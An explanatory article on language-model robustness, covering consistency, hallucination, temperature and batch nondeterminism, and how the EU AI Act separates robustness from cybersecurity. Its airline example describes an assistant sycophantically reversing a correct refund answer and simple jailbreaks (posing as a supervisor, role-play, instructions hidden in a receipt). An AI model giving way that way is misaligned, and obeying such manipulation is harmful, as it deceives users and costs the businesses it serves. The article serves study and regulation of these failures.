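# Robustness of generative AI models: consistent answers, hallucination and resistance to manipulation

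## What it means to call a language model robust

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service bots run on such models. People who buy, test or regulate these models often ask whether they are robust. Some mean that a model gives the same answer twice. Others mean that it does not make up facts, or that a determined user cannot talk it into producing harmful output.

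The term "robustness" is common in machine learning but has never had one settled meaning. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) point out in *Beyond generalization* that three of the field's most influential textbooks do not list it in their indexes. Researchers either give it a narrow technical sense, such as resistance to attack, or leave it undefined, while laws and technical standards have their own definitions. Robustness, defined broadly enough to cover all these uses, is how well a specified property of a system's output holds up under a specified kind of disturbance.

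### How a model produces text

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. English tokens mostly match whole words, but a twelve-word German title in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) splits into 27 tokens. In the book's main example, the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one of these, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The program repeats this step until the answer is complete.

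Each word the program chooses becomes part of the input for choosing the next, so an early difference affects the words that follow. If the program draws the first word at random according to those four probabilities, two runs will produce the same first word only about a third of the time.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random each draw is. It rescales the model's scores before they become probabilities, and the higher it is, the more often unlikely tokens are chosen. At the lowest setting, the program always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture give an example that begins "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding completes it with "the capital of France", while unrestricted sampling can produce "accordion Tuesday gravel". Developers cannot always adjust the temperature. Anthropic's model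 Claude Opus 4.7, for example, no longer has sampling parameters, according to documentation from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict each token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct token more likely. The network learns grammar and many facts because they help it predict. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, developers first train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses where people or another model preferred one, and finally on problems with a checkable answer, such as mathematics.

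Models learn much of their refusal behavior, meaning when and how to decline a request, from those preference pairs. In one pair from the textbook, a user asks how to embezzle money. In the preferred response, the model declines and points out that embezzling is a felony, while in the rejected one it starts explaining fake expense reports. Developers also put separate filters around a model. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model ships with safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous material, and when a request is declined, the calling software receives the stop reason "refusal" and the policy area. A refusal may therefore come from the model's training or from a separate filter, and a test of "the model" often tests both.

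A language model doesn't check whether the sentences it generates are true unless a developer attaches a search tool or a set of documents. According to Jurafsky and Martin, models can answer questions because answers are likely continuations of questions. A likely continuation is often correct, but many robustness problems come from the cases where it isn't.

### One refund question, asked five ways

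Suppose an airline runs a customer-service assistant on a language model, and a passenger asks it whether she can claim a refund after her flight. The airline requires passengers to claim refunds before departure, so the correct answer is no.

A passenger asks a language model whether she can get a refund for a flight she has already taken, and it answers no. When she repeats the question word for word, it answers yes. The model has failed at consistency, which means giving equivalent outputs to identical or equivalent inputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. Suppose instead that her wording reliably gets a no, but another passenger asks, "I flew on Tuesday, can I still get my money back?" and gets a yes. This is prompt sensitivity, a change in output when the meaning of the request stays the same.

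A third passenger gets the correct answer but replies that it can't be right and that he is very disappointed. The assistant apologises and reverses its answer. Sycophancy is giving way to a user's view or displeasure against the evidence. It differs from prompt sensitivity because the passenger has added something to the conversation, though nothing relevant to the airline's rule.

The next question is about flights that a partner airline operates. These flights have a separate rule, which was in neither the model's training text nor the documents it can consult. The assistant replies that passengers have 60 days. This is a hallucination, a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The assistant should have abstained by saying that it does not have the rule, and perhaps referred the passenger to a person.

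The last customer knows that he is not due a refund. He gets the assistant to approve one anyway by claiming to be a supervisor testing the system, or by asking it to play an airline with a more generous policy. A user's input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid is called a jailbreak. If he instead hides the instruction in a receipt that the assistant reads while handling a claim, the attack is called a prompt injection. An airline could stop both by having the assistant turn away anyone who mentions refunds, but it would then turn away honest passengers too, a failure known as over-refusal.

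A real dispute closely resembled the invented one. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not establish which of the five failures this was. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, which may not have run on a language model, and a single screenshot cannot show whether the same question would have drawn the same reply again.

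### The three parts of a robustness claim

"The assistant is robust" does not tell the airline which of these problems it has avoided. Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness always relates one thing to another, and they give the relation a form that carries over well to language models. A claim has to name a target (the property that must hold), a modifier together with the range of changes to it (the disturbance), and a tolerance (how much the target may move). In symbols, $T$ is robust to $M$ over the range $D$ with tolerance $\alpha$ if

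$$d\big(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in D.$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the target's initial state and its state after the change. The $do$ marks an actual or hypothetical intervention in which somebody sets $M$ to the value $m$ and observes what happens to $T$.

For the airline, a complete claim might be that the share of refund questions the assistant answers correctly falls by no more than two percentage points when passengers reword them in ordinary English. A tester can check this. A claim about rewording in any language, or about the share of unauthorised refunds, would need different evidence. The acceptable drop depends on how the model is used. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a much smaller drop for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers. They also see little sense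 in claims with an unlimited range, since every model performs worse under some conditions. Calling a model robust without naming a disturbance is therefore false if taken literally.

Hallucination fits the form less easily than the other failures. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that process sound, separates it from robustness. Hallucination is about whether a particular input supports a particular output, while robustness is about how behaviour varies across inputs. The passenger who asks about the partner airline is asking a new question, not a disturbed version of an earlier one. We can still make a robustness claim about hallucination, but the disturbance has to be something like a move from questions that the assistant's documents cover to questions that they don't, with the rate of unsupported statements as the target.

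Robustness is usually measured by comparing a model's performance with and without perturbations, which are changes to the input or surroundings that should not change the right answer. If $A_0$ is accuracy on the original questions and $A_p$ is accuracy on the perturbed ones, the loss is $A_0 - A_p$ and the share retained is $A_p / A_0$. Both depend on the starting accuracy. An assistant that goes from 95% to 90% retains about 95% of its accuracy, while one that goes from 60% to 59% retains about 98%. The second is more robust on either measure, but a user would be better off with the first because it is still right more often. Freiesleben and Grote therefore consider an analysis of robustness meaningful only if the model already performs well enough without perturbations.

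Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a robust model as one that generates consistent results or loses less performance on perturbed data. These are different properties. If an assistant gets 70 of 100 questions right in one wording and 70 right in another, its accuracy is the same, but it may have answered as few as 40 questions correctly in both wordings. In that case, 60 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

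### Average case and worst case

How to combine the results across many perturbations is a separate choice. The average case is performance over typical perturbations, and the worst case is performance under the most damaging one allowed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the worst-case version for attacks:

$$\text{AdvRobustness}(f) = 1 - \sup_{a \in \mathfrak{A}} \text{Risk}(a, f)$$

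In this formula, $f$ is the model, $\mathfrak{A}$ is the set of attacks the tester allows, and $\sup$ gives the highest risk among them. If risk means the probability that an attack ends in an undue refund, one attack that always works brings the score to zero, however many others fail.

The average and the worst case can differ greatly on the same data. Suppose the airline tries 1,000 phrasings of an undue claim, and 998 never succeed while two always do. The assistant refuses the claim 99.8% of the time on average, but 0% of the time in the worst case. An average over realistic questions is a fair guide for honest passengers, who choose their words without regard to how the model works. But a fraudster looks for the two phrasings that work, reuses them and perhaps posts them online, so the average is a poor predictor of how much he will cost the airline.

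Freiesleben and Grote use "robust" only in the strict sense. Their definition must hold for every change in the range, so a single outlier breaks robustness. They treat weighing scenarios by likelihood as a different activity, uncertainty quantification. People commonly use the word more loosely, including for an average drop in benchmark accuracy. Worst-case figures are also limited, because nobody can try every possible input to a language model. A tester reports the worst result found, and a more patient attacker may find a worse one.

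### Consistency and correctness

Suppose the airline now asks its refund question ten times in the same words. The correct answer is still no.

| | The right answer appears | The right answer never appears |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer stays the same** | Stable and right: "no" ten times | Stable and wrong: "yes, within 90 days" ten times |
| **The answer varies** | Unstable and sometimes right: "no" six times, "yes" four times | Unstable and wrong: "within 30 days", "within 90 days", "only by post" |

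The airline can find out which row its assistant is in, consistent or inconsistent, by asking the same question again. To find out which column, correct or incorrect, somebody has to look up the rule. Developers nevertheless often treat agreement as a sign of truth. In the technique called self-consistency, a developer samples several answers to one question and keeps the most common. This produces the correct answer in the lower left cell, where the assistant says "no" six times out of ten, but it doesn't change an answer that is consistently wrong.

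Stable wrong answers are common enough to matter. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent when the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning as that answer. Across nine sizes of downloadable Qwen and Llama models, unstable errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. One method looks for errors by measuring how much sampled answers differ in meaning. For one Llama model on science questions, it scored 0.88 on unstable errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A second model may help catch errors that resampling the first one misses. Of the questions on which one Qwen model made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% drew the same self-consistent error from a larger Llama model.

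Models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, leaving the weights unchanged. On 500 mathematics problems, reasoning raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 in the larger. The probability rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks, although several of the increases could be due to chance. Reasoning also cut by a factor of about 2.7 the share of problems on which the model was right less than half the time. A user of such a model therefore gets fewer wrong answers but is less likely to notice them by asking again.

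These experiments used open models of modest size, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial ones. Althoubi cites Ding's finding that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on hard science questions even when more than 80% of its sampled answers agreed. Students on a graduate course ran the tests and did not record the exact model version, so the figure is rough.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that applied medical concepts more consistently across related prompts were also more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. The analysis covered 440 pairings of a model with a medical concept and controlled for the models' benchmark scores on medical knowledge. The association was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.036), and it held only between models. Within a single model, consistency on a given concept did not predict where the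 mistakes would fall. This is too little evidence to conclude that consistency causes error, but it gives buyers a reason to check the more consistent assistant's answers before choosing it.

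## How law and standards separate robustness from cybersecurity

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and treats the three as separate properties. If the airline's assistant changed its answer because a passenger reworded a refund question, or let a fraudster talk it into a refund he wasn't due, a machine-learning researcher could call either failure a lack of robustness. Under the Act, the first failure concerns robustness, but the second probably falls under cybersecurity, which has its own paragraph in the article and will have its own technical standard.

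### Faults in paragraph 4, attacks in paragraph 5

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* covers robustness. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies, whether inside the system or in its surroundings. It specifically mentions interaction with people, so it plausibly covers a passenger's odd phrasing. Providers (the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name) can meet the requirement with backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

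Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. An attacker might tamper with the training data (data poisoning) or with ready-made components used in training (model poisoning), craft inputs that cause mistakes (adversarial examples), or extract confidential information.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the two paragraphs divide disturbances by cause, with unintended causes falling under robustness and intended ones under cybersecurity. Neither paragraph mentions intention, but the wording supports this reading, since errors "occur" while third parties make "attempts". The last item in paragraph 5's list of AI-specific vulnerabilities, "model flaws", fits this reading badly, because a model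 can have a flaw without anybody attacking it. Perhaps a flaw becomes a cybersecurity matter once somebody could exploit it.

Nolte and colleagues also note that the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults but simply "resilient" to attacks. The words "as possible" probably soften the duty on faults by excusing what no provider can achieve, though they could also be read as demanding the utmost, which would make that duty the stricter one. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had plain "resilient" in both places, and legislators added the qualification only for faults. Taken literally, the final text would oddly require only a best effort against accidents but full resilience against attackers, who look for the most damaging input they can find. The practical difference may be small, however, because paragraph 1 requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness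 and cybersecurity, and paragraph 5 ties security measures to the circumstances and the risks.

Paragraph 1 also requires systems to perform consistently in all three respects throughout their lifecycle. For a language model, this requirement is weaker than it sounds, because an assistant that answers 95% of refund questions correctly every month has kept its accuracy steady even if the same passenger would get a different answer on a second try. It is less clear whether the "inconsistencies" in paragraph 4 include answering both yes and no to the same question. The word fits, but the paragraph treats inconsistencies as something a system must withstand, and these are in the system's output.

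Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives an example of a robustness test in a non-binding guide for companies. The example system sorts reports into true and false, and its worst mistake is to dismiss a true report as false. The tester selects equal numbers of both kinds, randomly changes 5% of the words in each report and checks whether the system's classification stays the same. This measures how well the system handles random changes on average, whereas a test for paragraph 5 would have to look for the changes that affect it most.

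### Application dates and unfinished standards

Article 15 does not bind providers yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The late arrival of technical standards was one reason for the delay, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but legislators chose dates that do not depend on when the standards appear. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

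Providers need the standards because Article 15 contains no numbers. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) complain that it sets general objectives without metrics or acceptability thresholds. The Act leaves that detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the corresponding part of the law (the "presumption of conformity"). In its *General FAQ*, the Commission lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three separate items in its request for standards.

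The Commission cited the first harmonised standard for the Act in October 2026. It covers quality management, as the law firm Arthur Cox reports in *Horizon Scanner* (2026), and gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 but not with Article 15.

Work on a robustness standard has barely begun. In December 2025 AESIA still expected a joint standard on accuracy and robustness as part 2 of a series on trustworthy AI. By July 2026 part 2 was about transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, included no robustness standard in its list of major projects. Robustness has since become part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards body's project register, gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and lists no draft. That start date is about sixteen months before the first application date.

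The cybersecurity standard is further along. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft, prEN 18282, for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that allows a draft AI standard to skip the final vote if it gets a positive response in the comment stage. The comments are then left for the next version. Providers will therefore probably have a finished European text on attacks before they have one on ordinary faults.

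Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one general robustness standard, even when finished, can tell every provider which disturbances to test, since these depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They propose supplementing the general standards with standards for particular sectors and a shared repository of test methods that providers can add to. For the airline, a sector standard might specify what counts as an ordinary rewording of a customer's question and how far accuracy may drop.

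### Definitions that draw the line elsewhere

The Act's separation of robustness from cybersecurity is fairly recent. Nolte and colleagues trace it to the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. A single requirement in those guidelines, "technical robustness and safety", covered resilience to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. The Commission's 2021 proposal divided much of this into accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with separate paragraphs for faults and attacks.

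The final Act keeps the older arrangement in recital 27, part of the introductory text that explains the law's purpose. The recital summarises the 2019 guidelines and puts resilience against attempts to alter a system under technical robustness. Recitals do not create duties of their own, so a provider can't escape Article 15(5) by citing one. But courts use recitals to interpret unclear terms, and recital 27 and Article 15 use "robustness" differently.

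The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 causes the opposite problem. It defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could harm or disrupt network and information systems, their users or other people, which includes accidents. If a power failure corrupts the airline's refund database and the assistant starts giving wrong answers, the failure could be a cybersecurity matter under the 2019 law and a robustness matter under the AI Act. Nolte and colleagues see this as a conflict between the two laws, because the AI Act's concept of cybersecurity covers only intentional causes.

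International standards use yet another division. Tamponi and colleagues report that ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, lists adversarial data among the threats to robustness, along with unseen, biased or invalid data, external interference and environmental conditions. Under this list, the fraudster and the passenger with the odd phrasing would both pose robustness problems. According to AESIA, the same standard treats robustness as part of reliability. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on neural networks, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. Taken literally, no language model could meet that description, for the reason Freiesleben and Grote give against claims with an unlimited range. Tamponi and colleagues add that copyright restricts access to ISO standards, so researchers often use their own definitions.

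In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to Article 15. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) discusses robustness together with accuracy under "valid and reliable", and places adversarial examples and data poisoning under "secure and resilient". But NIST defines resilience as withstanding unexpected adverse events, whether or not they are attacks, so a sudden change in how passengers use the assistant could fall under either heading. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), covers only deliberate attacks. It sorts them by the attacker's goal, such as making a system unavailable, corrupting its outputs, extracting private information or, with generative models, getting round restrictions on misuse.

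A certificate of "robustness" can therefore include resistance to attack or leave it out, depending on which standard or law it refers to. An airline that buys an assistant certified under the ISO definition could reasonably expect some testing against adversarial inputs. If the certificate refers only to paragraph 4 of Article 15, the airline would need separate evidence that the assistant resists manipulation by fraudsters.

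### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

Most airlines would rent a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or buy an assistant that runs on one, rather than train their own. The Act calls such language models general-purpose AI models and covers them in a separate chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2025. According to The Legal 500, their providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

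Article 55 adds duties for providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. These providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

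Article 55 requires cybersecurity but, unlike Article 15(4), does not mention robustness, an omission that Nolte and colleagues examine. It has no accuracy requirement either. The duty to reduce systemic risks could arguably cover some of this, for instance if unstable answers endangered public health on a large scale, but it would hardly cover a wrong answer about a refund. The adversarial testing is also meant to find systemic risks, so the provider need not test whether customers can extract refunds they are not owed.

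The Act covers jailbreaks somewhat better. Recital 115, which explains the cybersecurity duty, mentions the circumvention of safety measures alongside model theft and unauthorised access. This suggests that a provider of a systemic-risk model should consider jailbreaks when protecting it. The recital also mentions accidental model leaks, so it divides intended from unintended causes less clearly than Article 15 does.

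The gap matters most to companies that build high-risk systems on other companies' models. Suppose a firm sells a recruitment assistant that runs on a large commercial model. From December 2027 the firm must make the assistant as resilient as possible to faults and inconsistencies, while the company that trained the model has no such duty under Article 55. The firm can test the assistant, add checks around it and route doubtful cases to a person, but it can't retrain the model, and with some models it can't change the temperature setting.

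### Is the scheming customer an "unauthorised third party"?

The airline's assistant would probably not be a high-risk system. Handling refunds is not among the sensitive uses that The Legal 500 lists, and an assistant that answers questions about fares is not a safety component of a regulated product. Ordinary liability law still applies, and Moffatt won his negligent misrepresentation case against Air Canada without any law on AI. But a health insurer could use the same model to assess risks and set prices, which is a high-risk use, and an applicant could try the same tricks on it. Because the airline is the simpler case, this section assumes that Article 15 applies to its assistant.

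Paragraph 5 applies to the customer who poses as a supervisor to get a refund he is not owed if he is an unauthorised third party and exploited a vulnerability to alter the system's outputs.

There is a reasonable case that he isn't. The airline invited him to use the assistant, and he did not steal a password or break into a server to reach it. NIST's taxonomy describes a person who attacks a model through his own prompts as its primary user, and reserves "third party" for someone who plants instructions in material that the model reads. He also may not have exploited a vulnerability in the technical sense. People lie to human clerks too, and we call that fraud rather than a cyberattack.

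The case that the customer is a third party seems stronger. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft cybersecurity standard, repeats the Act's list of operators: the provider, the product manufacturer, the deployer (here the airline), the authorised representative, the importer and the distributor. A customer is none of these. The draft also takes its definition of an attack from the information security standard ISO/IEC 27000, which mentions unauthorised use separately from unauthorised access. The customer had permission to ask about refunds but not to issue himself one. Paragraph 5 also expressly includes inputs designed to make a model err. People often submit these through ordinary access, so if the paragraph excluded attacks by legitimate users, it would miss many of the attacks it names.

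The draft standard defines "direct prompt injection" as an attack in which somebody gives a system crafted instructions to make it act contrary to its intended use. The instructions can come straight from the user, so the term includes much of what others call jailbreaking. If the final standard keeps this definition, a provider who follows it would have to treat a customer who attempts such an attack as a cybersecurity threat. The draft is not law, however, and courts could still read Article 15 differently once it applies.

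In harder versions of the case, the classification depends on the customer's intention. The draft's general definition of cybersecurity, which comes from recital 76, refers to "malicious" third parties, whereas paragraph 5 only requires them to be unauthorised. A passenger who tries the trick out of curiosity and cancels the refund afterwards is arguably unauthorised without being malicious. Another passenger might honestly but mistakenly insist that the airline owes him money until the assistant agrees. He attacks nothing, so his case belongs under paragraph 4, as a fault that arises from interaction with a person. A fraudster could type exactly the same words, so the airline would need to know the customer's intention to decide which paragraph the failure falls under.

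Paragraph 5 does not obviously cover an airline employee who uses the supervisor trick to refund a friend. He is clearly abusing the system, but he works for the deployer, so he may not be a third party. Yet insiders may know better than any customer which phrases work.

A provider can avoid most of these puzzles by measuring both how the assistant performs on average with honest customers and how it performs in the worst case with fraudsters. For the worst case, the draft standard has clauses on adversarial testing, red-teaming (simulated attacks) and assumptions about what an attacker knows. The same correction may help in both cases. For example, if the assistant has to check the flight date in the booking system before it can issue a refund, it won't give one to either the insistent passenger or the supposed supervisor.

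### Where a hallucination belongs

A hallucination, such as the invented deadline for partner flights, can occur without an attacker, so it fits more naturally under Article 15's requirements for accuracy or robustness than under those for cybersecurity.

Regulators mostly treat hallucination as a problem of accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) gives examples from data protection authorities, including Sweden's, which applies the accuracy principle in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to hallucinations. Its recommendations include letting a model retrieve documents, setting confidence thresholds and having people review outputs. The GDPR can help someone like the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as having murdered his children, but it protects personal data, so it does not cover an invented refund deadline.

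Under the AI Act, a false answer to a routine question also seems to be an accuracy problem. The Act requires providers to declare a system's accuracy and the metrics they used, and a hallucinated answer lowers any measure of how often the system is right. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, accuracy will have its own standard, part 4 of the series that includes robustness.

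For AESIA, one purpose of robustness is to preserve the accuracy that a system reached in testing, especially on new inputs within its domain. On this view, each rule that the assistant invents about partner flights is an inaccuracy. If the assistant is meant to handle partner flights, the drop in accuracy from the airline's own flights to the partner's is a failure of robustness.

Robustness may still be relevant if the airline never meant the assistant to handle partner flights. Recital 75 of the Act, which AESIA quotes, recommends mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation outside predetermined boundaries. For a language model, the closest equivalent is to abstain from answering. A model that makes up a deadline instead has failed to stop at the boundary. Accuracy alone seems a poor measure of that failure, because the model was never supposed to answer the question.

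Li and colleagues think the focus on accuracy is a mistake. They argue that people tend to stop checking a model that is usually right, so its remaining errors may do more harm, and that a response can mislead without containing a false statement. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how much harm either effect causes. Their definition of hallucination also includes oversimplified, biased and sycophantic answers, which explains part of their disagreement with regulators. Accuracy is a poor measure of bias or flattery, but it is a reasonable starting point for factual errors such as an invented refund deadline.

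Article 15 does not prescribe an accuracy metric, and much will depend on which one a provider declares. Two providers could each declare that their assistant answers 95% of questions correctly. One assistant might respond "I don't know" to the remaining questions, while the other makes up an answer every time.

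## Why the same prompt gets different answers

A passenger can ask an airline's assistant the same refund question twice and get a no, then a yes. This usually happens because the program draws each word at random. But answers can also differ with the randomness turned off, because of how computers round numbers or because the company that runs the model has changed something the passenger can't see.

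### Random draws and temperature

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose the model can choose between only two tokens, "no" with a score of 2 and "yes" with a score of 1. At temperature 1, "no" has a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%, and "yes" has 27%. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4 and 2, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. Temperature changes the gap between the tokens' probabilities but never their order. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs take the token with the highest score instead.

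Two runs agree on this token, both drawing "no" or both drawing "yes", 61% of the time at temperature 1 and 79% at 0.5. If an answer contained ten independent choices like this one, two runs would match on all ten less than 1% of the time at temperature 1 and about 9% at 0.5. Most real tokens are less evenly split between options, and many differences in wording don't change the meaning.

Multiple-choice questions let researchers compare answers without having to account for differences in wording. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open models each question from a general-knowledge test ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as consistently answered if the model chose the same option in at least nine of the ten replies.

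| Model | Consistent at 0.3 | Consistent at 0.7 | Consistent at 1.0 | Accuracy at 0.3 | Accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 25% | 11% | 59.0% | 42.8% |
| deepseek-llm-7b | 74% | 49% | 34% | 48.5% | 46.5% |
| qwen2-5-72b-instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| llama-3.3-70b | 98% | 96% | 94% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The larger models presumably put nearly all the probability on one option, so temperature has little effect on their answers. At temperature 1, the small DeepSeek model's overall accuracy varied by only about 0.3 percentage points between repeats, even though it answered just a third of the questions consistently.

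Even random draws are repeatable in principle. A computer's "random" numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) compares a language model to a simulation, which is random in design but gives the same result when rerun with the same seed. Repeating a language model's output also requires the same weights, input text, method of choosing tokens and numerical calculations, which are the hardest of these to hold fixed.

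### Rounding errors and batch size

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but it often doesn't make answers repeatable. This is because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1234 and rounds to 1230 each time it adds a 4, so the total is 1230. If it first adds the numbers in two pairs, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and 8. These add up to 1238, which rounds to 1240. The exact total is 1242.

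Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many cores that calculate at the same time. In September 2025, Horace He and others rejected the common explanation that answers vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip therefore adds their results in a different order each time. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on the blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, they repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result to the last bit every time.

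They found that the main cause is how servers group requests. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum for one request. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals. In the example above, splitting the sum between two cores changes 1230 to 1240.

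The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. No information passes between requests, but the passenger's refund question can still get a different answer because more people are asking about baggage.

Rounding changes a score only slightly, so at temperature zero it can change the output only when the top two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny numerical change can put "butter" first, and the model then continues with a different recipe.

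He and his co-authors gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct. The answers diverged further after that, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. Two runs picked at random would therefore have matched word for word less than 8% of the time.

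Longer answers are more likely to contain a near-tie. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, about 10% of 100-token answers and 63% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one flip.

### How much the probabilities move

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities that models assign to tokens. The researchers ran ten exam questions 50 times on four open models with 8 to 12 billion weights, using three NVIDIA chips and one from Huawei. They ran each question in a batch with 1 to 15 others. They compared runs only up to the first token where any diverged, so that every run had the same preceding text.

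Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts in both cases, so the difference comes from softmax. If the gap between two tokens' scores grows by 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, but one of 99% rises only to 99.1%. The variation grew with batch size and was similar on all four chips and across four sizes of Google's Gemma model, from 0.27 to 12 billion weights.

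Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding can also substantially affect text at temperatures above zero, because it changes the odds of each draw. This effect is probably small compared with the randomness of the draws themselves. Only about 1% of the probabilities they recorded varied by as much as 5%. If a token's probability rises from 50% to 55%, the drawn word changes in about one run in twenty, whereas two draws between equally likely tokens differ half the time.

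*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) looked at everyday requests such as summaries and gardening advice. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, accessed over the internet, with Llama 3.1 8B, run on a local machine. Nicholson ran each prompt 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature zero, the result was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama. At 0.7, it was 0.99 for both, so almost every run gave a different answer.

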